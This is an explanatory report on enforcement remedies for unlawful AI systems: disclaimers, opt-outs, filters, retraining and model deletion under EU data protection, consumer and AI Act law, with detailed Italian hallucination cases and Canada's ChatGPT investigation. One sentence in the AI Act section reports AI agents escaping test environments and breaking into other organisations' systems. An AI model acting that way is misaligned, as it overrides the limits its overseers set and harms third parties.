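# AI enforcement remedies: disclaimers and opt-outs versus changes to system behaviour

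## What can an authority require when an AI system breaks the law?

An enforcement case against an AI system may end with a fine, a remedy or both. A *remedy* is anything the company must do, or undertakes to do, at the end of the case, apart from paying a fine. It may have to publish a warning, rewrite its terms, let people refuse a use of their data, filter the system's answers, delete a dataset, rebuild the model or take the product off the market. Most remedies rest on data protection law, consumer protection law or the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence.

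Some remedies change the AI system's answers, while others change only the text around the system, such as disclaimers.

### A false answer and the layers behind it

Ida Morell keeps the books for a building firm in Austria. Years ago she testified at the trial of a former employer, whom the court convicted of fraud, and the local papers reported it accurately. When people ask a certain chatbot who Ida Morell is, the answer wrongly includes a fraud conviction. This is a *hallucination*, a model's answer that is plausible but false or invented.

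Five layers lie behind that answer. At the bottom is the training data, which includes the newspaper reports. Training turns the data into *model weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The weights contain no file on Morell that an employee could open and correct. They hold statistical associations, and one of these links her name to words about fraud. Around the model runs other software, which may include an *output filter* that blocks or alters some answers and leaves the weights unchanged. Users meet the interface, with its chat window, settings and functions. The outermost layer consists of the terms of use and the notices. (Many chatbots also search the web while answering, which adds a source of error that this example leaves out.)

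Suppose an authority upholds Morell's complaint and requires a disclaimer under the chat window warning that answers about people may be wrong. The model still produces the sentence about fraud. Some readers may discount it, but Morell has to rely on strangers to heed the warning.

An *opt-out* lets a person refuse a use of their data, usually in future training. Many opt-outs cover only users' own conversations, so they would not help Morell, who has no account. An opt-out open to anybody could keep the newspaper reports out of the next training run, but it would not change the present model.

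A filter on Ida Morell's name would stop the false sentence in that product, probably within days. The association would remain in the model's weights, so the sentence could reappear when a user misspells her name, or in another company's app that runs the same model without the filter. A crude filter would also block true answers about her and about anyone else with the same name.

Retraining is aimed at the association itself. The company could train the model again on different data, or train the existing one further on examples of declining to answer questions about private individuals. *Unlearning* methods also target the association, by trying to remove the influence of particular data without training again from the start. None of these methods guarantees a correct answer about Morell. The reports were true, and a model trained without them may produce a different false claim about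 a name that rarely appears in its training data, so somebody has to put the question to the new model and check the answer.

The effect of deletion depends on what the company deletes. Deleting the newspaper reports from its servers does not change the chatbot's answers, because the model does not look up its training data when it responds. A *model deletion order*, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data. This would stop the model from giving the false answer, but it would also end the model's correct answers, and a successor trained in the same way could repeat the error. A ban on offering the chatbot in Austria would leave the model intact, so an employer in Canada could still get the false answer, although Morell's neighbours would lose the ordinary way to get it.

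### A classification of remedies

The table orders remedies by the deepest layer of the product in use that a company must alter in order to comply.

| Remedy | What the company must alter | What changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure remedy (disclaimer, privacy notice, revised terms) | Terms, notices and wording on the screen | What people are told |
| Opt-out | A form or setting, and the data set aside for later models | What the company does with data |
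| Erasure of training data | The stored dataset | What the company does with data |
| Limit on access or functions (age check, removal of a feature, suspension, ban) | The interface | Who can obtain outputs, and of what kind |
| Output filter | The software around the model | Those outputs that the filter catches |
| Retraining, further training or unlearning | The model weights | The outputs of the model itself |
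| Model deletion order | The model weights, by destroying them | All outputs of that model |

Every remedy below the opt-out in the table is a *technical remedy*, meaning one that changes the training data, the model, its filters or the functions it offers. The opt-out and the erasure of data are near the top, even though training data comes before the weights when a model is made, because withholding or erasing data doesn't change a model that already exists.

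The scheme classifies an order by the least a company must do to comply. If an authority tells the company to stop the false answer about Morell, and a name filter would satisfy the order, then the order belongs with the filters, even if the company decides to retrain. A *redesign order* requires a company to change a product so that a stated harm stops or falls below a limit, but it doesn't specify which layer to change. How deep the change must go depends on how strict the limit is and how the harm is measured.

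The right-hand column separates changes that are easy to confuse. A new notice about training informs people but doesn't stop the training. An opt-out restricts how the company handles data from people who use it, but they keep talking to the same model. For Morell, only a change in outputs matters. Real cases mix these changes. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, and within weeks its developer OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Although a ban is a severe measure, this one led to changes in information, data use and access, none of which governed what ChatGPT would output about a particular person.

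The legal form of a remedy does not determine how deeply it changes the system. *Commitments* are measures that a company offers and an authority makes binding, closing the case without a finding of infringement. A *consent order* is an enforceable settlement with a US authority. Either can contain any remedy in the table, from a line of small print to the destruction of a model.

### Data protection law

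The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection statute, offers the most direct route to a remedy for someone in Morell's position. It requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have false data corrected. Article 58(2) lists the corrective powers of national supervisory authorities. These authorities can warn a company that a planned use of data is likely to break the law, or reprimand it for a use that already has. They can order it to grant a person's request or to rectify or erase data, temporarily or permanently limit or ban processing, and impose fines.

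Point (d) contains the broadest power for AI purposes. It allows an authority to order a company to bring its processing into compliance "where appropriate, in a specified manner and within a specified period". The legislature adopted those words in 2016 without language models in mind. Read literally, they would allow an authority to require a particular filter, test or retraining run, as long as the demand is proportionate.

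It was unclear how far these powers extend to a trained model, so the Irish authority asked for the view of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national authorities coordinate. The board answered in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). One question was what follows when a developer has trained a model on personal data without a legal basis.

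According to the board, an authority may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided that is proportionate on the facts. To judge proportionality, it may consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible.

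The EDPB describes retraining as something a developer can do to repair the infringement, which the authority may take into account before resorting to harsher measures. Its examples of orders do not include retraining, but they are not exhaustive, so an authority could still try to order it under point (d). The authority would have to work out what the order should contain without an EDPB template.

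The opinion treats opt-outs, output filters and unlearning as mitigating measures that can help make training on personal data lawful. Many developers justify this training by their "legitimate interest", a legal basis that holds only if the interests of the people concerned do not override it. According to the board, an unconditional opt-out before training, a filter that blocks the output of personal data, or a procedure for reporting memorised data can tip this balance in the developer's favour, provided the measure goes beyond what the law already requires. The same filter can therefore be a remedy for an infringement in one case and a reason to find no infringement in another.

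In the opinion, the board also considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, and that unlawful training should not affect such a model's later use. A model counts as anonymous only if, taking into account all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, there is an insignificant chance of extracting the personal data of people in the training set and an insignificant chance of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. A company's bare assertion that its model is anonymous is not enough. Even if the model is anonymous, the authority can still act against the original training. A firm that deploys somebody else's model should check whether the developer built it unlawfully, especially when an authority or court has already found that the developer did.

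The opinion is of limited help to Morell because the board considered only whether training was lawful, and her complaint concerns accuracy. The newspaper reports might have been lawful training material. Her better argument rests on the text of Article 58(2), which lets the authority order the company to grant her request for correction. The text leaves unclear whether a name filter counts as a correction.

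### Consumer protection law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. After a complaint and a hearing, the FTC can order a company to cease and desist, but most companies settle first and accept a consent order. Section 5 does not list remedies as Article 58(2) does. Courts require the order to be reasonably related to the unlawful practice, and within that limit the FTC has considerable discretion. It has required companies to delete models as well as change their advertising. A company that violates a final order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

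The remedy depends partly on whether the FTC alleges deception or unfairness. Deception concerns what a company led consumers to believe. If the maker had advertised the chatbot's answers about people as reliable, it could cure the deception by dropping that claim, even if the model kept producing the sentence about Morell. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Because the injury itself is the wrong, an unfairness case gives the FTC a firmer basis for demanding a change in the product.

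Under Regulation 2017/2394, each EU member state must give its consumer authorities a set of minimum powers. These include seeking or accepting commitments from a trader to end an infringement. If nothing else would be effective and consumers risk serious collective harm, an authority can also have access to a website or app restricted, or order an explicit warning to people who open it. National law sets the details. Article 27 of Italy's Consumer Code allows the competition authority to make a trader's commitments binding and close the case without establishing an infringement, unless the practice is manifestly unfair and serious. The authority has used this procedure in cases about chatbots' hallucinations. Because the company drafts the commitments, the extent of the remedy depends on what the company offers and what the authority insists on.

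### The EU AI Act

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes how the Act divides enforcement between the EU and national authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. National authorities deal with most other AI systems.

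Article 79 is the central provision at national level. It applies from 2 August 2026 and covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that such a system does not comply with the Act, it must require the operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In the 2024 wording, reproduced by Blue Note Logic, the authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less where other EU product law requires it.

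That could help Morell, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right, but non-compliance would be hard to establish. The Act's accuracy requirement covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the Commission notes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The same amendment added one prohibition that targets outputs. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

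Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model take measures to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It may also request risk mitigation where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A false statement about one bookkeeper falls far short of a systemic risk, so the power to request mitigation, which is the most capable of altering a model's behaviour, is not available in Morell's case.

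The AI Office prefers to hold technical compliance dialogues before using these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls such dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Dialogue can also end a case if the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that no further action is needed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law.

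Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets procedural rules that have been in force since 10 August 2026. Under these rules, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code for an evaluation, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on prima facie evidence of an infringement. It can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks binding commitments.

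The rules are less detailed on what happens after a withdrawal. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia for *The Law of Stop* (2026) and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. This last gap is serious for remedies because an authority could require a change to the model as a condition of resuming operation.

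By early December 2026 the Commission had used its information-gathering powers but, as far as its public statements show, none of its corrective powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In the autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter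 #115*).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 6 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings are a step towards a fine. The Commission does not have to open them before it requests a change to a model under Article 93, and it had announced no such request. National authorities had also begun work. Denmark's agency for digital government reported in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Since January 2026 the Commission has also been investigating sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but under a different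 law, the Digital Services Act.

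## What does a case that ends in a disclaimer look like?

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, closed three cases about chatbot hallucinations. The companies were DeepSeek, a Chinese developer; Mistral AI, a French developer that offers the chatbot Le Chat; and ScaleUp, a Turkish firm whose app NOVA AI gives access to other developers' models. Each case ended in commitments, with no fine and no finding of infringement. All three companies agreed to show Italian users a permanent warning, but only DeepSeek also made a commitment about the model itself.

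### What users saw before

Italians could use DeepSeek's web chat from November 2023. A line in the chat window read "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the conversation was in Italian. The terms of use warned more explicitly that outputs "may contain errors or omissions" and that the consequences of relying on them were "borne by you alone". These terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and click a link under "Legal & Safety" to find them. Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), set all this out in the letter that opened the case on 2 April 2025. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, reproduces the letter.

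Mistral showed no warning in Le Chat's windows. Its help centre said that Le Chat "can occasionally respond with incorrect answers or facts", but desktop users had to go through four screens to reach that page, and AGCM found it only in English and French, according to the opening letter in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025).

NOVA AI had no warning in the chat, the app or the terms. AGCM also objected to ScaleUp's description of the product. The website called NOVA "a revolutionary AI chatbot developed on GPT-4o & Gemini", and the app store listing added Claude and DeepSeek. Free users could use only GPT-4o mini and were offered a subscription if they put a question to any other model. According to the letter in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), customers could not work out what a paid plan would add.

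### The allegation

AGCM alleged breaches of Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Consumer Code, which prohibit unfair commercial practices, including misleading statements and omissions. It gave nearly the same reasoning in all three letters. It considered choosing one chatbot over a competitor's to be a "commercial decision", even if the service is free. A person who doesn't know about hallucinations makes that decision in the mistaken belief that the answers are fully reliable. The same belief can affect later decisions about health, money or legal matters.

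The letters describe hallucination as something all large language models do. They accuse the companies of failing to say so clearly enough, but do not treat hallucination itself as a violation.

The companies denied that users were uninformed. DeepSeek pointed to its existing notices and argued that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations (AGCM (2025)). Mistral argued that it was common knowledge that AI systems hallucinate, and that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began actively offering Le Chat in Italy through a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad (AGCM (2026)). ScaleUp argued in its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, the document containing its commitments, that people who choose a platform combining several models know more about AI's limits than the average ChatGPT user.

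If those defences are right, the new warnings give most users information they already have. AGCM did not have to decide whether the defences were right, because it closed the cases without a finding.

### What the companies undertook

The table summarises the three sets of commitments, with the Italian warnings in translation.

| | DeepSeek | Le Chat (Mistral AI) | NOVA AI (ScaleUp) |
|---|---|---|---|
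| Permanent warning at the chat box | "Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers" | "AI answers may not be accurate", with advice to verify them |
| Further warnings | On the sign-up page and in answers on sensitive topics such as medicine, law and finance | At the top of the terms of service | On the sign-up page |
| Other information | Terms in Italian, with links | Terms and whole website in Italian, with links from sign-up and log-in pages and app stores | Terms in Italian, with links; clearer account of plans and models |
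| Change to the model | Measures to reduce hallucinations | None | None |
| Time to comply | 90 days | Four months for the website; the rest was in place before the decision | 60 days |
| Date of decision | 16 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |

In the DeepSeek decision, AGCM considered the old disclaimer's phrase "for reference only" generic. It preferred the new sentence because it was in Italian, contained the word "always" and explicitly mentioned inaccuracies. It also gave weight to the banner's font, size and colour, and to the link to a fuller explanation in the terms. It concluded that consumers could make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service.

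That decision became a model for later ones. ScaleUp cited it as a precedent and argued that accepting similar commitments from NOVA AI would make the authority's enforcement consistent. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out in a commentary that the decision does not bind other developers. Still, it shows them what kind of banner AGCM considers effective.

The commitments have no end date. DeepSeek and Mistral each had 120 days from notification of the decision to report that they had carried out their commitments. ScaleUp had 90 days, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). If a company fails to honour its commitments, AGCM can reopen the case and impose a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. For repeated failures, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. It can also reopen a case if the facts change or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information.

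AGCM announced the three closures together on 30 April 2026, in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. It had issued the DeepSeek decision more than four months earlier, and the company's 90 days from that decision had run out in mid-March.

### DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations

DeepSeek also undertook to improve its models so that they hallucinate less. The plan has three stages. Before training, the company filters low-quality material out of the data. After the initial training, it trains the model further on specially written questions and answers, and uses a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, to penalise hallucinations. Once the chatbot is in use, it can search the web and prioritise authoritative sources. The first two stages aim to change the model weights, so on paper this is a fairly deep technical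 remedy.

The undertaking in DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) provides no way to measure success. It lists four kinds of hallucination (search, rewriting, legal and behavioural) without defining them. It doesn't state how often DeepSeek's models hallucinated in 2025 or how far the rate should fall. Nor does it include an agreed set of test questions, name an outside tester or specify which model versions it covers. Its only deadline is for a report showing that DeepSeek has implemented the measures, due within 90 days of acceptance. The closest thing to a metric is AGCM's statement that the company will reduce its models' hallucinations "on average in absolute value", but AGCM gives no figure.

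Several of the measures also predate the commitment. DeepSeek writes that it *has built* question-and-answer pairs, *has optimised* its reward model and *has equipped* the chatbot with web search, which users can turn on with a button. The clearest new measures are workshops to teach its business units Italian consumer law, followed by another set of question-and-answer pairs to tailor the model. DeepSeek has therefore committed to some further training but to no particular result, so it could report full compliance even if its chatbot gave as many false answers as before. PPC Land noticed this when AGCM announced the closures, and called independent verification of the promise an open question.

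AGCM considered the warnings, links and translations sufficient on their own to meet its concerns. It welcomed the technical measures as an addition, describing them as an experiment in the self-correction of AI models. That may be why nobody pressed for a figure. The promise is still binding, and AGCM could fine DeepSeek if it did none of the work.

### Why a warning could be the right remedy

The alleged wrong was a failure to give consumers information relevant to their choice, so giving them that information corrects it. In early 2025, an Italian who couldn't read English had no usable warning from DeepSeek. Under the commitments, that person sees one at sign-up, before deciding to use the service, and another in the chat window.

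Any sensible remedy would have included disclosure as long as some hallucinations remained, and AGCM accepted that current technology could not eliminate them. Even if AGCM had obtained a promise to halve DeepSeek's error rate, users would still have needed to know about the remaining errors.

Warnings are also easy to check. Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* describes the company's measures as concrete, precise, immediate to implement and easy for the authority to verify. Mistral has an interest in saying this, but it is true. An official can open Le Chat and see within a minute whether the warning is there. Checking a promised error rate would require test questions, a rule for grading the answers and new tests whenever Mistral replaced the model.

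The argument is particularly strong for NOVA AI. ScaleUp can't retrain the models in its app, such as GPT-4o and Gemini. It could filter their answers or drop the worst model, but it has the most direct control over whether it describes the service honestly. Its confusing account of its plans was also an information problem, and the commitments dealt with it in detail. ScaleUp agreed to show all plans and prices before purchase, and to explain that "unlimited" means no preset cap while "extended" means a finite amount greater than the basic plan's.

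All of this depends on what AGCM chose to allege. Article 20 also covers conduct that falls short of professional diligence, and DeepSeek cited its training data and technical safeguards as evidence that it met that duty. AGCM could in principle have argued that releasing a chatbot with an avoidably high error rate falls short of it. That would have been much harder to prove, because AGCM would have needed evidence of the error rate a diligent developer could achieve, but it would also have given AGCM a reason to insist on a specific error rate.

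The second effect AGCM described in its letters is on the decisions people make after reading a false answer. A warning is less suited to addressing this effect, because it improves those decisions only if people check the answer.

### What changes when the answer is false

Suppose the owner of a building firm in Bolzano is thinking of hiring Ida Morell, the Austrian bookkeeper who testified at her former employer's fraud trial. He asks DeepSeek about her in Italian, and it replies that a court convicted her of fraud. Before the commitments, this answer would have come with the notice "for reference only" in English. Now the same answer comes with advice in Italian to verify it.

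If he looks up the old newspaper reports and finds that Morell was a witness, the warning has worked. But the banner can't help him tell which answers need checking, because it appears below true and false answers alike. DeepSeek adds another notice when a question concerns a sensitive topic, whether or not the answer is wrong. A user who took the advice literally would check every answer and lose much of the benefit of asking a chatbot. Experiments on warnings could show how many people check answers at all, but neither the DeepSeek decision nor the Mistral decision cites one.

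If he doesn't check, hires somebody else and later regrets it, the commitments give him no compensation. Because AGCM closed the case without a finding, he also can't point to an established infringement if he sues. DeepSeek's terms made users bear the risk of relying on its answers, and the company promised to translate those terms but not to take on any of that risk. ScaleUp's revised terms go further, prohibiting the use of NOVA AI for medical, legal, commercial or "other critical purposes" and adding that anyone who uses it for these purposes does so at their own risk.

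Morell made no commercial decision and may never have opened DeepSeek, so AGCM's concern does not cover her. Her claim falls under data protection law, where European regulators consider that warning users of possible errors does not satisfy the duty to keep personal data accurate.

DeepSeek's technical promise would probably not help her either. The newspaper reports about the trial were accurate, so a filter for low-quality data would probably not remove them. Web search might bring up the true story, but only if the owner turns it on and the chatbot reads the reports correctly.

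### After the decisions

A second regulator could still act against the same chatbots. Because the companies operated online, AGCM had to ask the communications authority, AGCOM, for an opinion in each case. AGCOM declined all three times. It argued that the chatbots work like search engines and so come under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. AGCM disagreed and tested DeepSeek to support its view. When asked how it was, DeepSeek gave a friendly reply, whereas Google returned results about a song by Dalida. AGCM used such queries to settle who had jurisdiction, but in its decisions on DeepSeek and Mistral it reported no test of how often either chatbot gives false answers.

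AGCOM reserved the right to take its own action. The duties it listed concern what companies put in their terms, how clearly they communicate, and whether they deceive or manipulate users. A case based on those duties could easily end in disclosure as well.

Little is publicly known about the commitments' effect. A limited search in early December 2026 found no published compliance check on any of the three services, and no comparison of their error rates before and after the commitments. When AGCM announced the closures, it wrote that permanent disclaimers "have therefore been added" below the chat windows, although ScaleUp's 60 days had barely begun.

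In November 2026, AGCM opened a similar case against Use AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust*. Use AI is a subscription service that, like NOVA AI, gives access to several developers' models. The alleged failings include poor information about hallucinations, usage limits and the conversion of trial offers into monthly subscriptions. AGCM also alleges that the company left out information about customers' right to withdraw within fourteen days and obstructed those who tried to use it. The proceedings are due to finish within 270 days.

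## What have privacy regulators obtained from AI developers?

Since 2023, privacy regulators have obtained new notices, opt-outs, age checks, filters for training data and a year-long pause in one company's training plans. Companies made most of these changes during investigations, and few formal decisions have lasted. The table separates what authorities ordered from what companies did or promised.

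| Case | What the authority ordered | What the company did or promised | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Temporary ban, then conditions for lifting it | Privacy notice, opt-out from training, age check | Ban ended in April 2023; opt-out still on offer in 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2024 | €15 million fine and a publicity campaign | Appealed | Annulled in March 2026 |
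| ChatGPT, Canada, 2026 | Nothing; the authorities made recommendations | Filter for training data, notices, quarterly reports | Reports continue until OpenAI has met every commitment |
| Meta's AI training, Ireland, 2024–25 | Nothing | Pause, then notices, a better objection form, de-identification and output filtering | Training resumed in May 2025 |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil, 2024 | Suspension of training | Notices, simpler opt-out, no use of minors' data | Suspension ended in August 2024 |
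| Grok's training, Ireland, 2024 | Nothing; the regulator went to court | End to the disputed use of posts | Permanent undertaking |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Limit on processing Italian users' data | No settlement with the privacy authority | In force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Nothing; the authority made recommendations | Suspended downloads, added an opt-out | Downloads resumed in April 2025 |
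| Replika, Italy, 2023–25 | Block, then a €5 million fine | – | Fine announced in May 2025 |
| Character.AI, Italy, 2026 | €158,000 fine | – | Fine announced in July 2026 |

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of it from the press. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban and set conditions. By the end of the month OpenAI had introduced a notice, an opt-out and an age check, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again.

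The conditions also included an information campaign in Italy's main media by 15 May 2023. The Garante later concluded that OpenAI had not carried it out, and listed this as one of five infringements in its decision of 2 November 2024, which the Tribunale di Roma (2026) summarises in its judgment. The others were failing to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach, failing to identify a legal basis before training on personal data, giving inadequate privacy information, and having no system to verify users' ages.

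The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content approved in advance by the regulator. Neither measure required a change to the model, and false answers about people were not among the five infringements.

OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision. According to the Garante's account, it had ordered a publicity campaign twice without obtaining one.

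### Why the court annulled the fine

The case depended on the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule. When a company processes data across several EU countries and has its main or only EU establishment in one of them, that country's authority leads and the others cooperate with it. Without one, each national authority can act alone. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The Garante had opened its sanctions proceeding three weeks earlier and decided it in November 2024.

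The Garante argued that it could still punish the five infringements because they had ended before the Irish authority became the lead regulator. It referred to that authority only the matters it considered ongoing.

The court disagreed. The GDPR has no rule for when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the court relied on a 2019 opinion of the EDPB. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already adopted a final decision. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements. The Garante took this to exclude finished ones, but the court reasoned that "mainly" allows for them. The court also argued that if competence depended on whether an infringement was over, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which authority could bring the case.

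Having decided this point, the court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so it neither confirmed nor rejected the finding that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) object that the court never explained how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland has no such power, nobody can punish what OpenAI did at launch. They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. DeepSeek could open an office in one member state, have it recognised a month before a fine, and defeat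 every pending case.

This gap matters most for one-off failures, such as the unreported breach of March 2023. It matters less for hallucinations, because ChatGPT still produces them and Ireland can investigate them even if it cannot investigate past conduct. Other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland by the time of the judgment.

There is no public sign of an appeal by the Garante. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), on the Garante's website, describes the annulled decision as "temporarily removed".

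### The European taskforce on accuracy

In April 2023, after Italy banned ChatGPT, the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate the national investigations of the chatbot. The taskforce's May 2024 report addresses whether a warning can satisfy the duty to keep personal data accurate.

The GDPR treats transparency and accuracy as separate principles. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the EDPB taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes personal data to train a model, not to supply accurate information. Because users may still take an invented answer about somebody as fact, the taskforce expected OpenAI to explain that the model generates answers from probabilities and may make things up.

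The taskforce then wrote that measures like this explanation help to prevent misinterpretation but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. This helps Ida Morell, because a company could not answer her complaint by pointing to the banner under the chat window.

The taskforce did not, however, set an acceptable error rate or say which technical measures would be enough. It presented its views as preliminary. Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) reported that these views were shared by national authorities whose investigations were still going on. By March 2026 none of those authorities had published a final decision applying the principle to ChatGPT.

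### What Canadian regulators found

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023. Their report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The investigators interviewed OpenAI employees and tested the chatbot in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024.

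The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their own health and politics and about one another. OpenAI had not obtained valid consent and had described its sources too vaguely. OpenAI had also made it too hard for people to see, correct or delete information about themselves, and had launched ChatGPT without a finished policy on how long to keep personal data.

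In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was roughly 70 to 80% accurate on questions in nine fields, such as history and code, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The company said these tests did not measure answers about people. When the regulators asked for a figure that did, it cited an outside study that found a 3% hallucination rate. That study tested how well chatbots summarise a document they are given, which is much easier than answering a question about a person from memory. OpenAI then confirmed that it had never measured how accurate the two models generally were about individuals. It had only tested for false criminal claims about certain people.

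The regulators also examined the warning, which OpenAI described as prominent. In their tests, it was a line of small grey text at the bottom of the page, not next to the answer, that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They thought many users might miss it. Some answers included a caveat about the date of the model's information, but it often disappeared after the first reply.

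Users who did read the warning had trouble acting on it. GPT-3.5 never gave sources, and GPT-4 gave them only when it had searched the web. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project. When the investigators asked it to confirm this, it confidently repeated the claim.

Under Canadian federal law, personal information must be as accurate as its purpose requires. Errors matter less in a wedding speech than in an assessment of a job applicant, and people use ChatGPT for both. The regulators concluded that users must be able to judge whether an answer is accurate enough for their purpose. On this reasoning, the violation is largely a failure to inform users, so better information can do much to remedy it. The European taskforce started from a similar duty but considered informing users insufficient.

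### What OpenAI agreed to in Canada

OpenAI disputed the findings but negotiated over the recommendations. The table compares what the regulators first recommended with what they eventually obtained.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did or undertook |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums | Built a filter that masks personal details before training |
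| "Untrain" existing models, or show why that is impossible | Replied that it is not feasible; had retired both models |
| Measure accuracy about people and show the result in a more conspicuous permanent disclaimer | Published test results in technical documents; agreed to link to a help article from a blog post |
| Provide source links for personal information in answers | Added a web search function that gives links when it is active |
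| Display a permanent, conspicuous warning against sharing sensitive information | Agreed to show a notice before the first prompt to people who use ChatGPT on the web without signing in |
| Adopt a formal policy on keeping and deleting data | Adopted one |

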